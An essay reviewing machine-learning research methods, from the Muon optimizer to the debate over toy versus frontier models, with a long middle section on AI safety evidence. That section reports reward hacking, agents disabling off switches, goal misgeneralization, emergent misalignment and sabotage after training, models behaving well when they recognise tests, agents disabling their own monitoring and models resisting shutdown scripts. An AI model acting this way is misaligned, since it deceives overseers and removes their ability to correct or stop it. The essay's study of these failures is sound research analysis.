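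*Dion* (2025) questioned whether Muon would still add little computation at larger sizes. An early estimate had put the extra computation at 0.5 percent for a model the size of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters. The estimate assumed that no two processors repeat the same work, but the version by Liu and colleagues couldn't avoid such repetition.

Engineers have since made Muon much easier to use at scale. NVIDIA has added a distributed version to its library for training large models. PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's scaling and that of Liu and colleagues. The developers of the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 trained them with Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW in models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, and that unlike AdamW it kept improving with larger batches. But AdamW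 worked better for a small convolutional component of the 30-billion-parameter model, although Jordan recommends Muon for convolutional filters in image networks.

The evidence that Muon works is stronger than the explanation of why it works. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) report that updates work just as well if their directions get random sizes, or if the large and small sizes are swapped. If that is right, making the sizes equal, as Muon does, can't be what matters. So a method can carry over from small networks to large ones even if the original explanation for it is wrong.

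### What a shared system hides

Researchers often compare a new optimizer with a badly tuned old one, and contests like these correct that fault. Each step of Muon takes slightly longer than a step of AdamW, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much per step could take the record by switching back.

The replications suggest that overfitting to a shared test set is a smaller danger than many researchers feared. A more serious danger seems to be that a field can overlook problems and behaviours that don't appear in its favourite systems. A three-second run ends long before weights can grow too large for 16-bit arithmetic, so nobody in the CIFAR-10 contest needed to solve that problem. MNIST networks don't normally grok, and permuted MNIST made forgetting look easy to prevent. None of the three systems contains text, so researchers who worked only on them would not have encountered in-context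 learning from a prompt.

Shared test systems can also filter out useful methods. An optimizer that helps only in long runs or very large models will lose a speed contest on a small system, and few people will try it again. Muon won such a contest, so its success can't show how often this happens. To find out, someone would have to test a sample of the losing methods in large models, which is expensive, and few laboratories have a reason to do it.

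## What do gridworlds and deliberately misaligned models show about advanced AI?

Researchers who study a toy network can usually check their conclusions on a large one. AI safety researchers often can't, because they want to know how future systems might go wrong. Instead, they study simple agents that misbehave, and typically argue as follows:

1. A simple agent fails in some way, for example by disabling its own off switch.
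2. The failure comes from general features of training, not from peculiarities of the setup.
3. Advanced AI systems will share those features.

The conclusion is that advanced systems may fail in the same way. Anyone can check the first premise by rerunning the experiment, but the other two need separate evidence.

### Gridworlds with the problem built in

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine small environments designed to illustrate eight safety problems. An agent moves one square at a time on a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares and learns from rewards. Five of the environments also have a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the researchers really wanted.

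In the boat race, the agent was supposed to sail clockwise around a track. It earned 3 points whenever it entered a marked square in the right direction, so it could earn just as much by moving back and forth over one of those squares as by completing laps.

The off-switch environment has a square on the way to the goal that stops the agent for the rest of the episode half the time. A button off the direct route disables this mechanism. Each step costs 1 point, an episode lasts at most 100 steps, and reaching the goal earns 50 points. If the direct route takes n steps, an agent that ignores the button gets an average of

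½(50 − n) + ½(−100) = −25 − n/2

An agent that presses the button and reaches the goal in m steps gets 50 − m. That is better whenever m is below 75 + n/2, so pressing the button is worth even a very long detour.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both went back and forth in the boat race instead of completing it. The researchers had built this failure into the reward, and they write that such failures were "to be expected" because neither algorithm had any way to deal with them. They argue that designers of real systems will also write rewards that leave something out. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

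The off-switch result is better evidence about the second premise. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, as expected from theory for algorithms of its kind. Rainbow's indifference depended on a programming detail, namely which action it recorded when an interruption overrode its choice. Both algorithms were trained on the same reward, so training on rewards doesn't always produce the failure.

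In the remaining four environments, the reward measured what the researchers wanted. In one, agents learned to cross a lava lake by a bridge, which the researchers then moved by one square. Rainbow and A2C averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points, sometimes running straight into the lava. They had trained on only one layout, which gave them little reason to learn to look for lava.

Leike and colleagues also describe gridworlds as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that is unsafe in a simple environment is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. This argument is more convincing for the lava than for the boat race. The boat-race agent could not know that the designer wanted laps, whereas a language model has been trained on text about races and could probably infer it. A model that understood the designer's intention might still exploit the reward, but not because of ignorance like the gridworld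 agent's.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on simple video games and then changed one feature of each game. In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
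|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line to find | Yellow gem and red line | Usually chose the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected keys it didn't need |

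Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended.

The second premise has better support here than in the boat race. If "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every training level, the reward can't favour either. Which one the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn with that network and algorithm. This reasoning applies to systems of any size.

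CoinRun doesn't show how often training leaves two such goals unseparated. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels made the agent much better at seeking it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in the cheese maze, the agent kept relying on position until the region where cheese could appear was quite large. So the amount of variety needed to prevent the problem differs even between simple games. Training an advanced system can't cover every situation, so it probably leaves some goals unseparated, but CoinRun can't show which ones.

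It is also hard to say what the CoinRun agent's goal was. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 percent for a program that just moved and jumped to the right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to see whether their agent was heading for the wall or just going right. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent seem to have learned different goals.

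*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. If so, the agent never learned to notice coins, which is different from knowing about them and preferring something else. Safety researchers worry most about systems that understand what people want and pursue another goal anyway. CoinRun isn't a toy model of that case, though it does support the general point that reward doesn't determine which goal an agent learns.

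### Counting reward functions

Some researchers argue that agents with almost any goal would avoid being shut down, because they could achieve little afterwards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into theorems. A simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes illustrates the idea. A ghost kills the player if he goes left, but he can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death is best in two and a fruit is best in four, so an agent that always chooses the best outcome stays alive in two thirds of them.

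Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best future reward it could get from there. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can move at once to any of k states and stay there. Its power is then

k/(k + 1)

This is 1/2 if the agent has been shut down and has only one state left, 2/3 with two states and 10/11 with ten.

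The theorems assume an agent that acts optimally, sees its whole environment and has a finite number of possible states. The environment also needs a kind of symmetry, in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. The result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. In the claim that "most" reward functions favour power, every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

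Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later dropped the assumption of optimality. They require only that rearranging an agent's inputs, such as its rewards, can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. Their result even covers an agent that chooses outcomes at random, since it survives two thirds of the time in the Pac-Man example. This agent has no drive to survive and does so only because more of the possible outcomes leave it alive, so "seeking power" in these theorems can mean much less than in ordinary speech.

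Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that designers don't choose rewards at random. If an environment has one shutdown state and 999 others, shutdown is best in 0.1 percent of the ways to rearrange the rewards, but a designer can deliberately choose one of those arrangements. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards but reply that doing so may be difficult. Thorstad answers that the theorems don't establish this difficulty, so it needs a separate argument.

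He also distinguishes wanting some power from wanting enough of it to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too. This objection seems right. Turner and colleagues themselves say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

CoinRun suggests another gap. The original theorems describe agents that maximize a given reward, but the CoinRun agent stopped maximizing its reward when the coin moved. Turner and Tadepalli partly address this by treating the whole training process as the decision-maker, with the reward function as its input. Experiments are then needed to test whether a real training process can be redirected in the way their theorem requires.

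### Training language models to misbehave

Language models are much closer to the systems that worry safety researchers. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, argued that there was almost no evidence about the most serious failures, such as a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later. They proposed building models with parts of such failures on purpose, and described four degrees of realism:

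1. The model misbehaves when researchers explicitly train or prompt it to.
2. It misbehaves in a setup that makes misbehaviour especially likely.
3. It misbehaves after ordinary training.
4. It misbehaves even after training designed to prevent it.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving the model a lot of help to produce the failure at first and then gradually removing it, which makes their plan a kind of bridging experiment. A failure that depends on a lot of help is only an existence proof, while one that still occurs after the help is removed would be evidence about how likely the failure is in practice.

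The first level can take very little training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models with 7 to 20 billion parameters that began to flatter users or agree with them too readily (sycophancy) after ten passes through about 20 examples. Such a small set of examples probably brought out something the models could already do.

Emergent misalignment belongs roughly at the second level. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

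Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then produced the effect in much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models with as few as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

These rates depend on a small set of questions. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which reuses the training settings of Edward Turner and colleagues, each model answers each of eight questions 50 times. A rate of 12.5 percent could mean the model answers one question badly every time, or it answers every question badly one time in eight. Only the second would suggest broad misalignment, so researchers should report the rate for each question.

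These experiments support the third premise better than gridworlds do, because the models share their architecture and most of their training with widely used systems. The second premise is weaker, since developers don't normally fine-tune a model on nothing but bad advice. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment produced on purpose may have different causes from misalignment that arises by itself, so a remedy for one might not work on the other. They recommend producing misalignment in many ways and looking for recurring causes. This is robustness analysis, but if all the models come from narrow fine-tuning, the results they share may hold only for models trained that way.

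### Traces of narrow training

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a specific way in which such models may be unrepresentative. They studied 33 model organisms built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Six had emergent misalignment, and most of the others had learned false facts or a secret word. The researchers fed 10,000 ordinary web texts to each model and to the original it came from. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

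average of (h′ − h)

where h is the original model's internal activity in its middle layer and h′ is the fine-tuned model's. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, yet the difference often revealed its subject. Minder and colleagues then added a multiple of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answered unrelated requests. One model trained on risky financial advice was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and promoted high-growth stocks instead.

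An AI agent that received these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Removing the trace made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which suggests that they had overfitted to a single subject.

This matters when researchers use model organisms to test methods for detecting misalignment, though it doesn't affect the claim that fine-tuning can make a model misbehave. A method that catches every one of these models may be detecting the subject of the fine-tuning, in which case it would miss a model whose misalignment arose during broad training.

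Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. A similar change may remove emergent misalignment. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on a mix of half ordinary chat and half the same kinds of harmful advice. Only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18 percent, give or take 8. The researchers attribute the low rates to the chat data, although their base models also differed from those in some of the earlier experiments. If they are right, results from models fine-tuned only on narrow data overstate the risk of misalignment for developers who mix in plenty of ordinary data.

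### A warning from ape-language research

A different objection concerns how researchers interpret what they see. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They think the earlier researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

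In one anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a compound word, or she may have named the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace later studied film of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs copied ones his teachers had just made.

If researchers tell a language model to pursue a goal at all costs and it then deceives someone, the deception may come from the instruction or from the many stories about rogue AI in its training data. Researchers can't tell from a transcript, however striking, whether one of these explains the deception or the model has a lasting goal of its own.

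One reply is that some harms don't depend on what happens inside the model. A system that disables a safety mechanism is dangerous even if it is only imitating a story. Researchers can also control their experiments far better than Terrace could. They can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, remove one sentence from the instructions and count how often the behaviour changes. Running and reporting such controls answers the complaint about anecdotes, but the theory is still missing. Researchers still have to specify, preferably before they read the transcripts, what a scheming model would do differently from one that is playing a part.

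### Misbehaviour that nobody staged

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, studied a model under conditions closer to ordinary training. Its subject was reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task to earn reward without doing what the designers wanted. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such exploits and trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempts at sabotage.

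This was partly staged, because the researchers supplied the information and chose tasks they knew the model could exploit, so it would fall between the second and third levels of realism. But they also tested a possible cause by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The wider misbehaviour therefore depended not only on the cheating but also on how the training presented it.

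OpenAI has published cases of its agents misbehaving without anyone setting out to make them do so. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that the company had described 19 such cases. A few days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company said this could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

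After an incident like this, researchers no longer need a toy model to prove that an AI agent can go beyond the limits its designers expected. But a single incident doesn't show how often this happens, and one case in a thousand runs would be far more alarming than one in a billion. It also doesn't show what caused the behavior, because there is no matching run that differs in only one way.

Model organisms could help find the cause of an incident. Suppose the agent may have read its instructions too broadly, or training may have rewarded it for getting around obstacles. Researchers could build one model with each fault and give both the same tasks with clearer instructions. If only the first model improved, they could try the same test on the agent from the incident. If clearer instructions didn't help that agent, its developers could retrain it without the suspect rewards and see whether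 the behaviour went away. Outside researchers could build the two models, but they would need the company's help for the retraining because they don't have the agent's weights or training data.

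## Should research start from toy models or from frontier systems?

AI agents now misbehave even when no one is trying to make them, so safety researchers can study some failures directly in frontier models, the most capable current models. Some have concluded that most researchers should start with these models and use toy models only for special purposes. Others think researchers still need to understand a small network before they can understand a large one. People on both sides know toy models well. Neel Nanda, who worked out with colleagues how a small Transformer adds numbers by rotation, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that steers researchers away from such networks.

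### The case for starting with toys

Simon and colleagues want a theory of how networks learn that resembles a branch of physics, and they call it learning mechanics. Physicists solved simple systems, such as the hydrogen atom, and used them to build intuition about more complicated ones. Simon and colleagues think researchers can likewise use solvable networks to learn which phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic networks.

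One objection is that competent people have tried for decades without producing such a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, that theorists can now check an idea with a quick experiment, and that major sciences usually took at least several decades to develop.

Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of the whole model is a long way off, but say that "local theories" of its parts already help engineers. For example, engineers using ordinary gradient descent can often double the number of examples in each batch, double the learning rate and halve the number of steps, with little change in the course of training. Theorists explained this rule by treating training as a continuous random process. The same approach suggests that with optimizers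 such as Adam, the learning rate should rise by a factor of only √2 when the batch size doubles. Engineers can use both rules without knowing what the model learns.

Their list of useful local theories also includes the rules for tuning a wide network by experimenting on a narrow one, and optimizers such as Muon that theory helped motivate. The tuning rules are a strong example, but Muon is a weaker one because later experiments cast doubt on the usual explanation of why it works.

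Liu proposes a three-stage plan. First, researchers train simple networks on simple data and catalogue everything that happens, including failures that seem related to those of large language models. Then they train realistic networks on simple data. Finally, they move to real data, which he considers the hardest step because it requires people who understand the data. He puts experiments and breadth ahead of proofs.

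Liu seems too optimistic in calling the second stage "almost trivial" once the first is complete, on the grounds that researchers will be combining parts they already understand and adding corrections for how the parts interact. The plateau formula of Zucchet and colleagues failed after just one modest step of this kind, so the corrections may turn out to be most of the work.

### The case for starting at the frontier

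Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Nanda's team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It now wants each project to have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and the proxy task is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the goal.

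The team's main example concerns a test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user. The difference between the two is a list of numbers, v. During the tests, they changed the model's activity h to

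h − cv

where c sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, points out that nobody could have done this a year earlier, when models were much worse at noticing tests.

The change might also have caused some of the misbehaviour, if v contained something related to misbehaving as well as to being tested. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it happened here. Artificial models are still useful even in this example, because researchers can check such a method on a model organism trained to behave differently in tests. They know how that model should behave once it no longer notices that it is being tested.

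The second piece of evidence is the experience of Nanda's team with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very long list, in the hope that each direction stands for something people can understand. Researchers used this method to search for features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 making the sum match the original activity more closely, but couldn't tell how much a smaller error mattered. It learned much more after it turned to proxy tasks. The team had predicted that classifiers built on these directions would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. But the directions were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents which people and places it knows facts about.

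This is good evidence for testing methods on useful tasks, but weak evidence about toy models. Researchers can waste a year on a realistic system too, and this team was already working on real language models.

A third example shows that work on a real model can be simple. Some models that were solving mathematics problems disabled a script that would have shut them down before they finished. Researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took precedence. When they stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent disabled the switch because doing so earned more reward, which would have been the wrong explanation for Gemini's behavior.

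Google DeepMind advises researchers who want to explore freely to start in a "robustly useful setting", one worth studying under several different plans for making AI safe. It excludes toy models, constructed model organisms and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, because it is too easy to spend time on quirks that won't generalize. The team says there can still be great projects in these settings, but it expects such projects to have a more convincing goal and proxy task. One proxy task it recommends is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, so its objection is to exploring artificial models without a specific aim.

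Other critics of toy tasks point out that people can often guess the mechanism in advance. Someone who knows trigonometry could guess the circuit for modular addition and then look for it. But people use neural networks mainly for problems that nobody knows how to solve by hand, so a method that relies on good guesses may not scale. These critics also complain that researchers rarely explain why they chose one toy task over another, so readers can't tell whether they chose it because the result was clean.

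### Replies to the pragmatists

Some critics of the pragmatic approach replied that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs this way. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and a rule that research must prove useful within ten years might have discouraged both. Defenders answered that most progress comes in small steps, and that researchers can greatly reduce the risks from AI without understanding intelligence from first principles.

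The argument from Newton and Darwin has some force, but it leaves out the curious people whose work led nowhere. Google DeepMind accepts that some interpretability researchers should follow their curiosity. It thinks too many already do, though it admits that the number is hard to judge. It recommends exploring for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a task that shows whether the discovery is real. That may work better for studying a finished model than for developing a theory.

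Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse Transformers, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing software by changing settings until it works again, without knowing why. Such a fix can fail without warning. He expects AGI to be very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it.

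Gao also argues that researchers who pursue full understanding can measure their progress by removing everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the model still works. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of at least 1,500 channels. Gao's team explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models that were easier to interpret.

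He hopes researchers can produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and use what they learn to do the same for GPT-2. One commenter on his post wanted to start with even smaller, one-layer models and add layers only after understanding those completely. Another thought the goal was unattainable because AI systems absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. That objection seems right about full understanding, but it doesn't rule out learning general principles from small models.

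In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) partly agrees with both sides. He wants researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that illustrate a method in the hope that others will find a use for it. He notes that when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis. He also wants deeper theory, and he credits the discovery of induction heads, which researchers studied partly in very small models, with leading to better alternatives to attention.

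### A critic who changed his mind

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the case for learning mechanics in *Quick Paper Review* (April 2026). He thought Simon and colleagues had shown that there would be some theory, but not that it would be broad or useful. In his view, the field had mostly explained what people already knew from experiments. The main exception was the method of tuning narrow networks to find settings for wide ones, and he thought engineers could have found that by trial and error or with a simple toy model. He also said that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, which someone checking a model for deception would need to know.

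Days later, Chan partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought the tuning method was the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but after more reading he saw that Yang had built on earlier studies of how signals pass through very wide networks with random weights. Chan now says this line of work has made cumulative progress and produced predictions that experiments have confirmed.

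That is a reasonable change of mind. We have more reason to expect further successes from other theorists if several groups reached this one step by step than if it depended on one exceptional person. But it is still only one practical success, and Chan continues to doubt that anyone will soon explain why large networks generalize or which features they learn. He also doesn't think the tuning method itself makes AI safer.

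In the comments on his first review, Chan also says that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because they led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading AI company uses in production. Chan thus cites sparse autoencoders as a success of toy models, while Google DeepMind cites them as a warning. Both could be right. The method turned out to be useful for some purposes, and researchers put more effort into it than those uses justified.

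### Where the two sides really disagree

Part of the dispute is about time. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they think a theory of learning could solve in the next decade. Their time horizons are therefore closer than the dispute suggests. But Google DeepMind considers AGI within two to five years likely enough that it especially values results in that period. A theory developed only after dangerous systems arrive would be of little help.

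They also disagree about how much will carry over from one generation of models to the next. Google DeepMind expects the first truly dangerous systems to look roughly like current language models. If Gao is right that those systems will look very different, findings about today's frontier models may not apply to them either, and starting from a realistic system loses much of its advantage. Google DeepMind concedes that people who expect large changes should favour topics that have stayed relevant across many kinds of network. Its example is superposition, which researchers have studied largely in toy models.

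The two sides disagree less about what counts as progress than about when to test for it. Simon and colleagues tell newcomers to value understanding over high benchmark scores, while Google DeepMind wants even ambitious projects to show results on proxy tasks. But those tasks can test understanding. For example, if one direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply. A prediction from a toy model could be tested in the same way. Google DeepMind would check after weeks, while a theorist might need years.

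Diaz-Rodriguez argues in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, which favours large laboratories. He proposes that researchers develop an idea in a simple setting, predict what trace it should leave in a modern network, and design an experiment to look for it. For instance, the kernel theory of very wide networks implies that a realistic network should behave like its linear approximation early in training. The match should be closer in wider networks and fade as features change. Other researchers tested this on image networks and found the early match.

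Google DeepMind replies that its preferred methods, such as changing a prompt and reading a model's reasoning, are cheap enough for outsiders to use. That is true of many projects, but not those that require a model's weights or training data. For example, when another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after clearer instructions, Google DeepMind couldn't investigate because it had no access to the weights. Toy models will remain attractive to people who want to change how a network is trained but can't afford to retrain a large one.

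### Putting numbers on the choice

We can compare projects by estimating

value = p × q × w / c

where p is the chance of a clear result, q is the chance that the result carries over to the systems that matter, w is its worth if it does, and c is the cost. Suppose a toy project has an 80 percent chance of a clear result and a 10 percent chance that the result carries over. A frontier project has chances of 40 and 70 percent. Both results would be worth 100, but the toy project costs 1 and the frontier project costs 10. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how easily the answer changes.

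| Assumption | Toy project | Frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as above | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Only 2% of toy results carry over | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Toy results come late and are worth a quarter as much | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Checking each clear toy result in a large model costs 5 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

With the original costs and worth, the toy project is the better choice as long as more than 3.5 percent of its results carry over. Few people could say whether the true figure is 2 percent or 10 percent, so it isn't surprising that informed researchers disagree. The last row matters most in practice. A toy result costs little to produce, but nobody can rely on it until someone has tested it on a realistic network, so the total should include the cost of that test.

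The formula also gives a small chance of a huge success the same score as a good chance of a moderate one. A 1 percent chance of something worth 1,000 and a 50 percent chance of something worth 20 both score 10. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda described his change of mind as moving from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". A single researcher may reasonably prefer the second, while a field with thousands of researchers can pursue some of each. Google DeepMind is advising on what one more researcher should do, and it calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several". The formula also scores each project separately, so it undervalues a toy result that changes which experiments other people run.

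### Does cheap AI labour favour toys?

Sceptics of theory sometimes argue that AI systems will understand themselves before people understand them. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people need to understand AI systems in order to oversee them. The third point is the strongest. The second is a forecast, and the period in which people working with AI outperform AI alone might be short, so it is a weak basis for a research programme that could take a decade.

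AI labour could also help people finish ambitious projects in time. A commenter on Gao's post suggests judging such projects by where they could lead with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. But AI labour can help frontier research too. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes training AI assistants to interpret other models. An assistant learns to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity, but everything the assistant learns has to pass through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. Google DeepMind also reports that agents can already carry out some investigations in its field.

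Suppose AI makes labour ten times cheaper but leaves the price of computation unchanged. If labour is nine tenths of the toy project's cost, that cost falls to 0.19 and the project's value rises to about 42. If labour is four tenths of the frontier project's cost, that cost falls to 6.4 and the project's value rises to about 4.4. The toy project would then have the higher value even if only a little over 1 percent of its results carried over.

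But most of that advantage disappears once we include the checks. Suppose the check on a large model, which cost 5, consisted of 2 for labour and 3 for computation. It now costs 3.2, and the toy project's value is only 2.9. Agents that run thousands of toy experiments would also find many effects that exist only in the setups where they found them, which would lower the share that carries over to large models. Cheap labour therefore favours toy models most when researchers can confirm the result on a large model at little extra cost, as when an engineer tries a predicted learning rate in a run that was already planned.
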